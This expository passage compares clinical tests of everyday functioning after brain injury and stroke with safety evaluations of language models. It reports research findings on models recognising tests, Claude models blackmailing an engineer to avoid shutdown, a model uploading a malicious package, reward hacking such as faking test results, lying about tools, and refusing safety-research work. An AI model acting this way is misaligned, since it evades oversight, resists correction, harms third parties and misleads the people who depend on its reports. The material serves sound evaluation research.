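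The two senses of ecological validity also need different evidence. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* points out that people have to judge whether a test resembles daily life, whereas a prediction can be compared with what the patient later does. Researchers do not always say which sense they mean. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* lists authors who apply the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, often without defining it.

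Whether tests reflect everyday functioning became a more pressing question for neuropsychologists when brain scanners arrived. Until then, clinicians had used tests partly to work out where in the brain an injury lay. According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, scans reduced that need, and the profession moved from measuring deficits towards describing how well people could function.

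Conventional tests gave some information about everyday ability. In 2003 Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe reviewed six studies of tests of *executive function*, the ability to plan, switch between tasks and keep to a goal. *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia* summarises the review as finding that test scores in all six studies were significantly associated with clinicians' or relatives' ratings of everyday ability, but not with patients' own reports. A significant association can still be weak, and some patients score normally on these tests even though their daily lives are clearly disorganised.

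### The Multiple Errands Test

Shallice and Burgess studied three such patients in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). All three had head injuries that involved the front of the brain. They scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on various other tests meant to detect frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess then sent them shopping in a London street near the hospital. The procedure, now called the Multiple Errands Test, goes as follows:

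1. The examiner gives the patient a list of errands and some rules. Some errands are simple, such as buying a brown loaf. Others take more thought, such as finding out the information needed to send a postcard. One rule is to spend as little money as possible.
2. The patient decides what to do in what order and sets off, without prompting.
3. The examiner follows and records errands left undone, broken rules, misunderstood instructions and wasted effort, such as a second trip to the same shop.
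4. The examiner compares the errors with those of healthy people.

None of the errands was hard, but all three patients had severe difficulties. They typically spent too long on one task and left too little time for the rest. They also did badly on a second test, taken indoors, in which they had to divide a short period among six simple tasks, so the street setting probably didn't cause their difficulties. In both tests the patient had to decide when to switch tasks, whereas in most office tests the examiner decides that.

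Three patients are enough to show that someone can pass office tests and fail at errands, but not how often this happens. The result is most useful as a guide to test design. A realistic test has to let patients make the decisions they make in daily life, which matters more than realistic surroundings. By that standard, a typical safety prompt is like an office test, because it presents one request and the model only has to decide how to answer it. An agent at work has to notice for itself when something in a long job has become dangerous, as it did in the robot experiments described earlier.

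This realism has drawbacks. Taking patients to the shops takes staff time, and local businesses may have to consent. Shops also differ, so hospitals have written their own versions of the test. Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019) explain in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* that the number of versions makes it difficult to establish how reliable and valid the test is. They developed a version that can be used unchanged in any large department store that meets set criteria. A hospital that adopts it can compare its patients with those elsewhere, but no longer tests them in the streets where they shop.

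### Observation effects

A patient on the errands test also knows that an examiner is a few steps behind. In *Spatiotemporal gait patterns during overt and covert evaluation*, Robles-García, Corral-Bergantiños and colleagues (2015) studied how knowing one is observed affects walking. They asked 15 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy people to walk naturally, and measured them both openly and without their knowledge. Participants walked faster, with longer and less frequent steps, when they did not know they were being measured, so an ordinary gait test would have made them look slower than they were. Robles-García and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small.

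*All eyes on you* found the reverse for speed. People walked faster when a large group of researchers watched them than when no researchers were there. The two studies set up observation differently, so their results may not conflict, but a clinician can't derive a fixed correction from them. The effect of being watched seems to depend on who is watching and what the person being watched thinks the observers want.

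The direction of the observation effect is clearer when everyone knows the right behaviour. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, trained observers recorded how often hospital staff cleaned their hands when they should have. Compliance was 24 percentage points higher under open observation than under covert observation, and earlier studies had found gaps of 7 to 34 points. The gap also differed between occupations. Suppose nurses and doctors both clean their hands 50% of the time when they don't know they are being watched, but open observation adds 30 points for nurses and 10 for doctors. An open audit would then show 80% for nurses and 60% for doctors, and the hospital would send the doctors for training even though both groups usually perform equally well.

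### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests of language models resemble the hand-washing audit more than the gait study, because developers have trained the models on what counts as good behaviour. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term does not assume that the model is conscious, since an exam-style question may be enough of a clue. If a model behaves better when it picks up such clues, its scores will be too high, and if some models pick them up more readily than others, the rankings may be wrong too.

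Testers can measure evaluation awareness in several ways. They can show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests, or search its written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. They can also train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to distinguish tests from ordinary use based on the model's internal activity. Or they can add a clue to a prompt about whether it is a test and see whether the response changes.

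*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used all of these methods on open-weight models, 37 of them in the largest experiment. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Twenty-four of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it larger did.

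Much of this skill was recognizing exam format. To separate format from purpose, Nayan and colleagues also used some test prompts that were casual and some everyday prompts that looked like benchmark questions. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at spotting tests dropped to about 0.5.

In 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use, but a model that behaved well only under examination should have complied more often when told that the situation was real. When the researchers altered the internal activity of one Llama model, it likewise became safer when pushed towards "deployment" and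 less safe when pushed towards "evaluation". These models are fairly small, and a sentence in a prompt may not change whether a model treats the situation as a test or as real, so the experiments do not settle how stronger models behave.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. In that pair, models that were better at recognising tests changed their compliance less when the framing changed (−0.79). With about 35 models, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.33 would not reach significance, so the study may have missed modest correlations. Even so, a tester can't infer from a low score on one measure that the others are low.

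The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to build tests that models do not recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and invented the output of the software tools. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

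A model might suspect a test because the surroundings look fake or because the task is unusual. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took real coding tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. They showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The surroundings were therefore fairly convincing. The sabotage scenarios were still easy to pick out, often because the stakes were higher than in ordinary coding work. More realistic software won't remove that clue. The clue would matter less if companies routinely gave models such sensitive work, because models would then have the same suspicions in real use.

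The institute found no sabotage, but this result is more reassuring for some models than for others. When it reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, while a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute could not read GPT-5's reasoning. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that no one would notice.

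One finding did carry over to ordinary work. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request to format text for the study on the grounds that the research involved deception. The researchers saw only two such refusals in their own work, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it is some evidence that the scenarios predict behavior in ordinary work and don't just resemble it.

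Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the company's Beam model mentioned tests when it answered safety prompts and when it answered prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The rates were similar, except on jailbreaks, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting one. Reflection warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Training could also make a model mention tests less without making it less aware of them, much as Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less but did not reduce how many it took.

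Reflection has also begun a trial that resembles the errands test. Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of the company's New York office, where it finds suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Andon Labs, Reflection's partner in the trial, caps Beam's spending and requires human approval for bank transfers. Because these controls block some actions, the partners plan to record what Beam attempts as well as what it achieves. They have no results yet. They intend to turn selected moments into tests for other models, so that every model would be tested in exactly the same situation, which is difficult for clinicians to arrange on a shopping street.

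### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has found a way to test a model under nearly ordinary conditions before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
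3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use a grading model to count each known kind. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

In the terms used for clinical tests, the replayed conversations provide resemblance and the final step checks prediction. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lies about what a software tool reported. The sample left out business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models and conversations with attached files, so it represents much, but not all, of ChatGPT's use.

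A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. For nine of the categories, OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 and 7 of only 13 cases, and the researchers reconstructed the forecast for nine of them after the event. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts were right 16 times. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses in the 13 cases concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, a ceiling effect like the one on the FIM's communication items.

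The forecasts of actual rates were less successful. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
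| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple, but it wrongly forecast that calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something, would nearly disappear. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of three.

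Overall, the simulation did not beat that simple assumption (*p* = 0.66). It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the test used a form of log-loss, which gives most weight to errors in common categories. The simulation lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lies about tools, so the overall result depends heavily on those two categories and is little evidence about the rest. The simulation did better where behaviour changed, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

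The timing of the forecasts weakens the claim that they predicted anything before release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these did not significantly beat either the assumption of no change or the difficult prompts. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, when the model was already in use but before they looked at the results. After they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, the new forecasts beat the difficult prompts, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047).

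To find the cause of the large errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. Because the users' questions were the same, any difference from its real replies had to come from the simulated surroundings. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. If the surroundings had been simulated perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since corrected.

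Replaying real conversations largely prevents models from recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The model classified almost every transcript from conventional tests as a test, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

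Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation, and a new model could do damage if it acted on live systems. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. In an experiment with coding tasks from its own staff, a judge model had to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services.

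### What the replays miss

OpenAI says that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million replies. By the formula used earlier for repeated attacks, a simulation of a million replies has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

of containing even one such failure. Yet a service that handled a billion messages would produce about 100. OpenAI therefore treats the simulation as an addition to adversarial testing, which is the right response to the objection about catastrophic harm.

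An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the graders are right. The same graders count misbehaviour before and after release, so if they overlook some kind of harm both times, the two numbers will match and both will be too low.

The method still counts symptoms, since all 20 categories are faults. A model could score well on most of them by being unhelpful, and only the category for needless requests for confirmation directly penalises overcaution. The procedure doesn't require the categories to be faults. OpenAI notes that the procedure could simulate any property of a model in use, so a developer could grade the same replies on whether they gave the user what the situation called for.

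Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the work because ChatGPT's conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried the method with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. With the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for an outside auditor to use alone.

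### Weighting failures by exposure

A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of request in its natural proportion. A benchmark does not, so a tester has to put the proportions back. The method that Yu and colleagues propose, mentioned earlier for self-harm and hate, is

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

Here are the results for all four of their categories, with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates and the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat:

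| Category | Refused | Share of real queries | Not refused, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The last two rows use the refusal rates from the review's appendix. The review's main table swaps the rates for violence and sexual content, and also swaps their results, but leaves the query shares in place. With the rates in that table, the products would be 153 for violence and 901 for sexual content, but the table lists 1,150 and 120.

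The model refused sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but in ordinary use it would let through almost ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones, and about a thousand times as many as self-harm requests. A sexual request was only nine times as likely to get through as a self-harm request. The rest of that difference comes from people making sexual requests much more often.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5.4 in use offer only a rough check, because OpenAI counted replies that broke its rules, whereas Yu and colleagues counted requests that the model did not refuse, and the models are two years apart. Sexual content was the most common disallowed content, at 110 per 100,000 replies, and self-harm was the rarest, at 3.7. Hateful content was more common than violent content, though, the reverse of their order in the table.

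Exposure does not measure harm, because a thousand sexual stories that a policy forbids may do less damage than one set of instructions for suicide. Yu and colleagues extend the multiplication to legal costs in a worked example about copyright, for a chatbot service with 1,000 users a day. Without their rounding, the calculation is as follows. The service receives 3.65 million queries a year, of which about 0.95% are jailbreaks. If 0.6% of these succeed in extracting protected text, there are about 207 infringements. If 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim, the service can expect 0.4 claims a year, which comes to about $13,000 at a typical award of $31,591.

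Nearly every step in the calculation is a guess. It treats all jailbreaks as attempts to extract protected text, which overstates the risk, and it uses a typical award, although rare, enormous awards would raise the average. The calculation is still useful because it shows which six numbers a company would need. The benchmark supplies only one of them, the 0.6% success rate.

### People and models together

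All these methods grade what the model writes, but what happens next depends on the person who reads it and on what that person thought to tell the model. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, described in their 2025 paper *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance or stay at home. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while the others used any source they liked.

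When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the people without an assigned model.

The models had enough knowledge to help, but users often did not benefit from it when making their decisions. Users left out relevant symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with poor ones that a layperson could not tell apart. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. Neither limitation justifies the original test, which gave the model a complete description of the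 case and so left out the exchange with the user, where the problems arose. Most office tests had likewise left out what Shallice and Burgess's patients found difficult, because the examiner decided what came next.

When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the results did not predict how real people would fare either. OpenAI's replays avoid part of this problem because the messages come from real users, but each replay ends with the model's reply. A grader could pass that reply as accurate and harmless even if the person who read it then stayed at home with a condition that needed an ambulance.

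## Judging whether a treatment or training method worked

A developer who runs a safety test before and after fine-tuning faces the same questions as a therapist who times a stroke patient's walk before and after treatment. Each has to work out whether the difference between the two scores exceeds measurement error, whether it is big enough to matter, and whether the training or treatment caused it. Even if all three are true, the change may not appear outside the test.

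### Detectable and important change

*Responsiveness* is an instrument's ability to detect change in a patient. A reliable instrument can lack it. For example, the modified Rankin Scale has only seven grades, so a patient may get much better at dressing but stay on the same grade, and trained raters will agree on that grade before and after the improvement.

For a single patient, clinicians use the *minimal detectable change*, the smallest change that exceeds measurement error. It depends on the *standard error of measurement* (SEM), which is roughly how much a patient's score varies from one test to the next when the patient has not changed:

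SEM = standard deviation of patients' scores × √(1 − ICC)

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The formula for the minimal detectable change uses an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that comes from testing stable patients twice. It includes √2 because both scores contain error, and 1.96 because 95% of the differences caused by error alone are smaller than the minimal detectable change.

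Suppose walking speeds in a group of stroke patients have a standard deviation of 0.30 metres per second and an ICC of 0.90. The SEM is then 0.095 and the minimal detectable change is 0.26. If one woman's measured speed rises from 0.60 to 0.80, her therapist can't be confident that her walking has changed.

In 1989 Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt proposed a different threshold, the *minimal clinically important difference*, the smallest change that matters to the person treated. For walking speed after a stroke, researchers often use about 0.15 metres per second. The woman's gain of 0.20 is large enough to matter if it is real, but too small to distinguish from measurement error. Her therapist could reduce the error by timing several walks on each occasion and averaging them.

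Researchers disagree about how to set the important difference. *Anchor-based* methods compare score changes with an outside judgment. For example, a researcher asks patients after treatment how much better they walk, then takes the average gain of those who answer "a little". But people remember their earlier state poorly, and their answers partly reflect how they feel now. The result also depends on the choice of anchor and on the patients. *Meaningful Gait Speed Improvement During the First 60 Days Poststroke* (Tilson et al., 2010) used improvement on the modified Rankin Scale as the anchor and arrived at 0.16 m/s. *Meaningful Change and Responsiveness in Common Physical Performance Measures in Older Adults* (Perera et al., 2006) put a small meaningful change in gait speed at 0.05 m/s.

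*Distribution-based* methods do not use an anchor. One rule sets the threshold at half the standard deviation of patients' initial scores, which would be 0.15 in the example. The rule is easy to apply but uses no information about what patients value. If a researcher recruited patients with more similar walking speeds, the threshold would fall even if the patients' needs were the same.

The choice of outcome measure affects how many patients seem to improve. Darcy et al. (2025) treated 18 stroke survivors with a walking device and tested their balance several times afterwards. At every test, at least 72% exceeded the minimal detectable change on the Berg Balance Scale, but the corresponding figure for the Timed Up and Go test was 44%. The study had no control group, so neither result shows that the device caused the improvement.

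An important change may not be statistically significant, and a statistically significant change may not be important. Juntendo University reported in 2025 that average walking speed rose by 0.15 metres per second with spinal stimulation and treadmill training combined, 0.26 with stimulation alone and 0.19 with treadmill training alone. Only the combined treatment's gain, the smallest of the three, was statistically significant, because significance also depends on the number of patients and how much their changes vary. The university suggests that the combination may work better than either treatment alone. But a significant gain in one group and non-significant gains in the others do not show that the groups differ, and the combined group improved least on average.

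Applying a threshold meant for individuals to a group's average can also mislead. In the arm trial described earlier, the average gain was smaller than the important difference, but almost half of the participants gained at least that much.

### Detectable change in a safety score

Suppose a model passes 67% of a safety test with 400 prompts, which is about the average pass rate in the HarmBench audit. If the prompts are a random sample of those the tester might have used, the standard error of the score is

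√(0.67 × 0.33 / 400) ≈ 2.35 percentage points

Using the sampling standard error of 2.35 points in place of the SEM gives 1.96 × √2 × 2.35 ≈ 6.5 points. Two models tested on separate samples of 400 prompts would have to differ by about 6.5 points to exceed sampling error, so a rise from 67% to 71% would be weak evidence of improvement.

Developers can do better by giving both versions of a model the same prompts, so that neither gets an easier set. The error then depends on how many prompts change result. If only the new version passes *b* of the *n* prompts and only the old version passes *c*, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

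√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose again that the score rises from 67% to 71%, a net gain of 16 prompts. If the new version passes 24 prompts that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one passed, the threshold is about 2.7 points, so the rise exceeds sampling error. If it instead gains 60 prompts and loses 44, the threshold is about 5 points and the rise does not exceed it. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the two percentages.

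Neither calculation covers differences between training runs. A clinical trial measures a treatment's effect on many patients, but a developer may judge a training method by a single model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained the small model Olmo 7B twice on coding exercises that it could cheat at. They changed only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. In a test of misconduct afterwards, one copy framed a colleague in 65% of cases and the other in 39%. A longer test would have measured each copy more precisely, but only more training runs could show which result is typical.

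Safety scores have no accepted threshold for an important difference. There is no patient to report whether the change has made life better, and many people affected by harmful outputs never use the model. The value of a one-point improvement also depends on the starting level and the kind of harm. Cutting a failure rate from 33% to 32% prevents about 3% of the failures, while cutting it from 2% to 1% prevents half of them.

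Developers could try to set an anchor by finding what change in a score corresponds to, for example, half as many confirmed incidents in use. They would need incident records for many versions of a model, and the most serious incidents are too rare to provide enough data.

### Coaching and daily steps

Clinical researchers have also had to find out which treatments change daily life. Wright, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Protocol for promoting recovery optimization of walking activity in stroke (PROWALKS)*, note that the few earlier trials to measure daily walking long after a stroke had generally found no increase, even when speed and endurance improved. They planned a trial to compare three 12-week programmes:

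- *Fast walking:* Participants walked on a treadmill for 30 minutes a session at a demanding heart rate, then practised everyday skills such as turning and carrying objects.
- *Step coaching:* Participants wore a Fitbit and had a personal step goal, which rose as they met it. They discussed with a therapist what stopped them walking more and how to get round it.
- *Both:* Participants did the fast walking and had the step coaching.

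*Increasing Activity After Stroke* (2024) gives the results for 250 people at least six months after a stroke:

| Programme | People | Change in steps per day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walking | 89 | +406 | −63 to 876 |
| Step coaching | 81 | +1,542 | 1,014 to 2,069 |
| Both | 80 | +1,307 | 752 to 1,861 |

Only the two groups with coaching increased their steps significantly. Compared with fast walking alone, coaching alone added about 1,136 more steps (95% confidence interval roughly 435 to 1,837, calculated from the published standard errors), and the combination added about 901 more (181 to 1,621). The trial gives no sign that fast walking added anything to the coaching, although the researchers had expected the combination to do best.

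During the test weeks, participants wore a separate Fitbit with its display covered so they couldn't see their step count. They still knew that someone was counting, and the coached groups had spent 12 weeks trying to raise that count. Their therapists had talked with them about laps around the home as well as walks to the mailbox. Laps are good exercise, but a patient can add many steps this way without getting back to the shops or to church.

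Coaching may not improve walking ability. *Effectiveness of Self-Monitoring Approach Using Fitness Trackers to Improve Walking Ability* pooled two stroke trials with 162 participants and found that feedback on activity made no difference to walking speed or distance. A gain at 12 weeks also doesn't show that people keep walking more once the coaching stops, so the PROWALKS researchers planned further tests six and twelve months after the start. *Maintenance of improvements in walking activity in individuals with chronic stroke* (Thompson, McCartney and colleagues, 2025) reports on the follow-up.

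### Learned non-use and the transfer package

Therapists had tried a similar approach with the arm. The psychologist Edward Taub and his colleagues cut the sensory nerves from one forelimb in monkeys. The monkeys stopped using the limb, although they could still move it. Taub attributed this to learned non-use, the habit described earlier in stroke patients. The monkeys began using the limb again after the researchers restrained the good one for several days.

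*Constraint-induced movement therapy* applies this idea to people after a stroke. The patient wears a mitt on the good hand for most of the day, typically for two weeks, and practises with the weak arm for several hours a day. The therapist makes the tasks harder in small steps, which is called *shaping*. The therapy also includes a *transfer package* to carry the gains into daily life. The patient signs a contract that lists activities to do with the weak arm at home, keeps a diary, reports on the arm's use every day, and works through obstacles with the therapist.

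Taub, Uswatte and colleagues (2013) isolated the package's effect in *Method for Enhancing Real-World Use of a More Affected Arm in Chronic Stroke*. They randomly assigned 40 people who had had a stroke at least a year earlier to four groups. The groups trained with or without the package, and with either shaping or plain repetition. Everyone trained for 3.5 hours a day over ten weekdays. Gains on the Motor Activity Log, the questionnaire about everyday arm use, were 2.4 times as large with the package as without it, whichever kind of training people had. The gains were still there a year later.

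Patients' reports can be inaccurate, as the sensor studies showed. Filling in the Motor Activity Log every day is also part of the package, so some of the difference may reflect a change in how patients answered. But the package increased gains on a laboratory test of movement too, and that test doesn't depend on how patients describe their arm use.

If non-use is a habit, coaching might help more before the habit forms. Ezeugwu, Iyizoba and colleagues (2026) tried a 12-week programme to reduce sitting and increase steps soon after a stroke, described in *Feasibility of Behavioral Intervention and Guided Stepping Training Early Post-Stroke (BIG STEPS)*. Their pilot had 28 people, too few to establish whether early coaching helps more.

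### Safety training for chats and for agents

Anthropic found a similar gap between training and use in its Claude 4 models. When researchers tested the models in fictional dilemmas that tempted them to misbehave, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without software tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not carry over well enough to agents.

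The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% of cases. When the responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training on near-copies of this test did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit, even though the training looked almost completely successful on the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues considered the blackmail a sign of a wider fault and warned that such training may "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem".

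Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice worked better. These were plain chats in which the model itself faced no temptation. This training did as well on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and it produced the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit. Chat training can therefore improve how a model behaves as an agent, depending on what the chats contain. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

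More varied practice also helped. Scores on the agent dilemmas improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to existing chat exercises, even though the tools were no use for the request. Like the transfer package, this prepares for conditions outside the usual training, but the transfer package relies on the patient's effort between sessions, whereas a developer changes the model's parameters directly.

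Anthropic tested its own methods on its own models, and its tests have since missed serious problems. It has used these methods in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% for misconduct on the dilemmas. But in one of the hacking exercises described earlier, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

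Anthropic then built a replica of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A 50-point difference would exceed sampling error even with 30 runs per model. The implications for real systems are less clear, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

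### Reward hacking and wider misconduct

Bad habits learned in training can also spread to other tasks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward-hack, or cheat, in its coding exercises later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward hacking as highly generalisable.

Two attempts to find the same spread in public models had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, got models to hack consistently but found wider misconduct only in some models and tests. One copy of Olmo 7B, among the most misaligned models, framed a colleague in 65% of cases but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of questions about its attitudes and goals. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training prompts included hints about the shortcuts, showed little increase in misconduct.

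In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding tasks. The models found many shortcuts, including replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. They also hacked more in unfamiliar tasks, particularly coding ones. But a general audit of GPT-OSS found no significant change, and tests of character and sabotage showed essentially no new misconduct in either model.

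Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general tendency to misbehave, though they say that longer or better-tuned training might have had wider effects. A developer who ran only the general audit would have concluded that the training had done no harm, and would have missed the serious fault that coding tests reveal. A training method therefore needs tests both close to the training tasks and far from them.

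### Conduct that depends on expected rewards

A model may behave well only because it has learned what graders reward. This differs from recognising a test, since a model could expect grading in any situation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured the tendency as follows:

1. Write a large set of fictional articles, papers and textbooks which state that the grader rewards honesty, while OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed at any cost.
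2. Write a matching set in which the grader and the leadership swap preferences.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same test and compare how often they are honest.

The *grader gap* is the honesty rate of the first copy minus that of the second. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100, and one whose honesty depends on neither has a gap of 0. Using two opposing authorities matters because fine-tuning on any documents about honesty might make a model think of honesty more often.

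In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it can't complete the task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap was small in the early version and large in the late one. As a check, they measured GPT-OSS 120B before and after other researchers trained it to reward-hack. Its gap on a neutral coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 points.

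The o3 run had no safety training, so the results do not show how safety fine-tuning affects the gap. A developer could test this by measuring the gap before and after. If a model's honesty score rose while its grader gap stayed large, the training would probably have taught it what graders reward without making it honest when it expected other behaviour to be rewarded.

### Recovery and compensation

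Levin, Kleim and Wolf (2009) make a related distinction in *What Do Motor "Recovery" and "Compensation" Mean in Patients Following Stroke?*. They define the two terms at three levels:

| Level | Recovery | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | Tissue regains a function it had lost | Tissue acquires a function it did not have before |
| Movement | The patient moves as before the injury | The patient makes the old movement in a new way |
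| Activity | The patient does the task with the usual limbs | The patient does the task with other limbs, such as opening a packet with one hand and the teeth |

A test that records only whether a patient can reach a cup will not distinguish someone who straightens her elbow from someone who leans forward because she can't straighten it, so a therapist has to watch the movement.

The definitions do not transfer directly, because a language model has no earlier healthy state to recover. Developers can still ask whether training changed the tendency that produced the misconduct or added something that prevents the misconduct only under some conditions. Good conduct that depends on an alarming keyword or an expected reward would be an example of the second. For evidence, developers can test the model in new settings and after further fine-tuning, and examine its internals.

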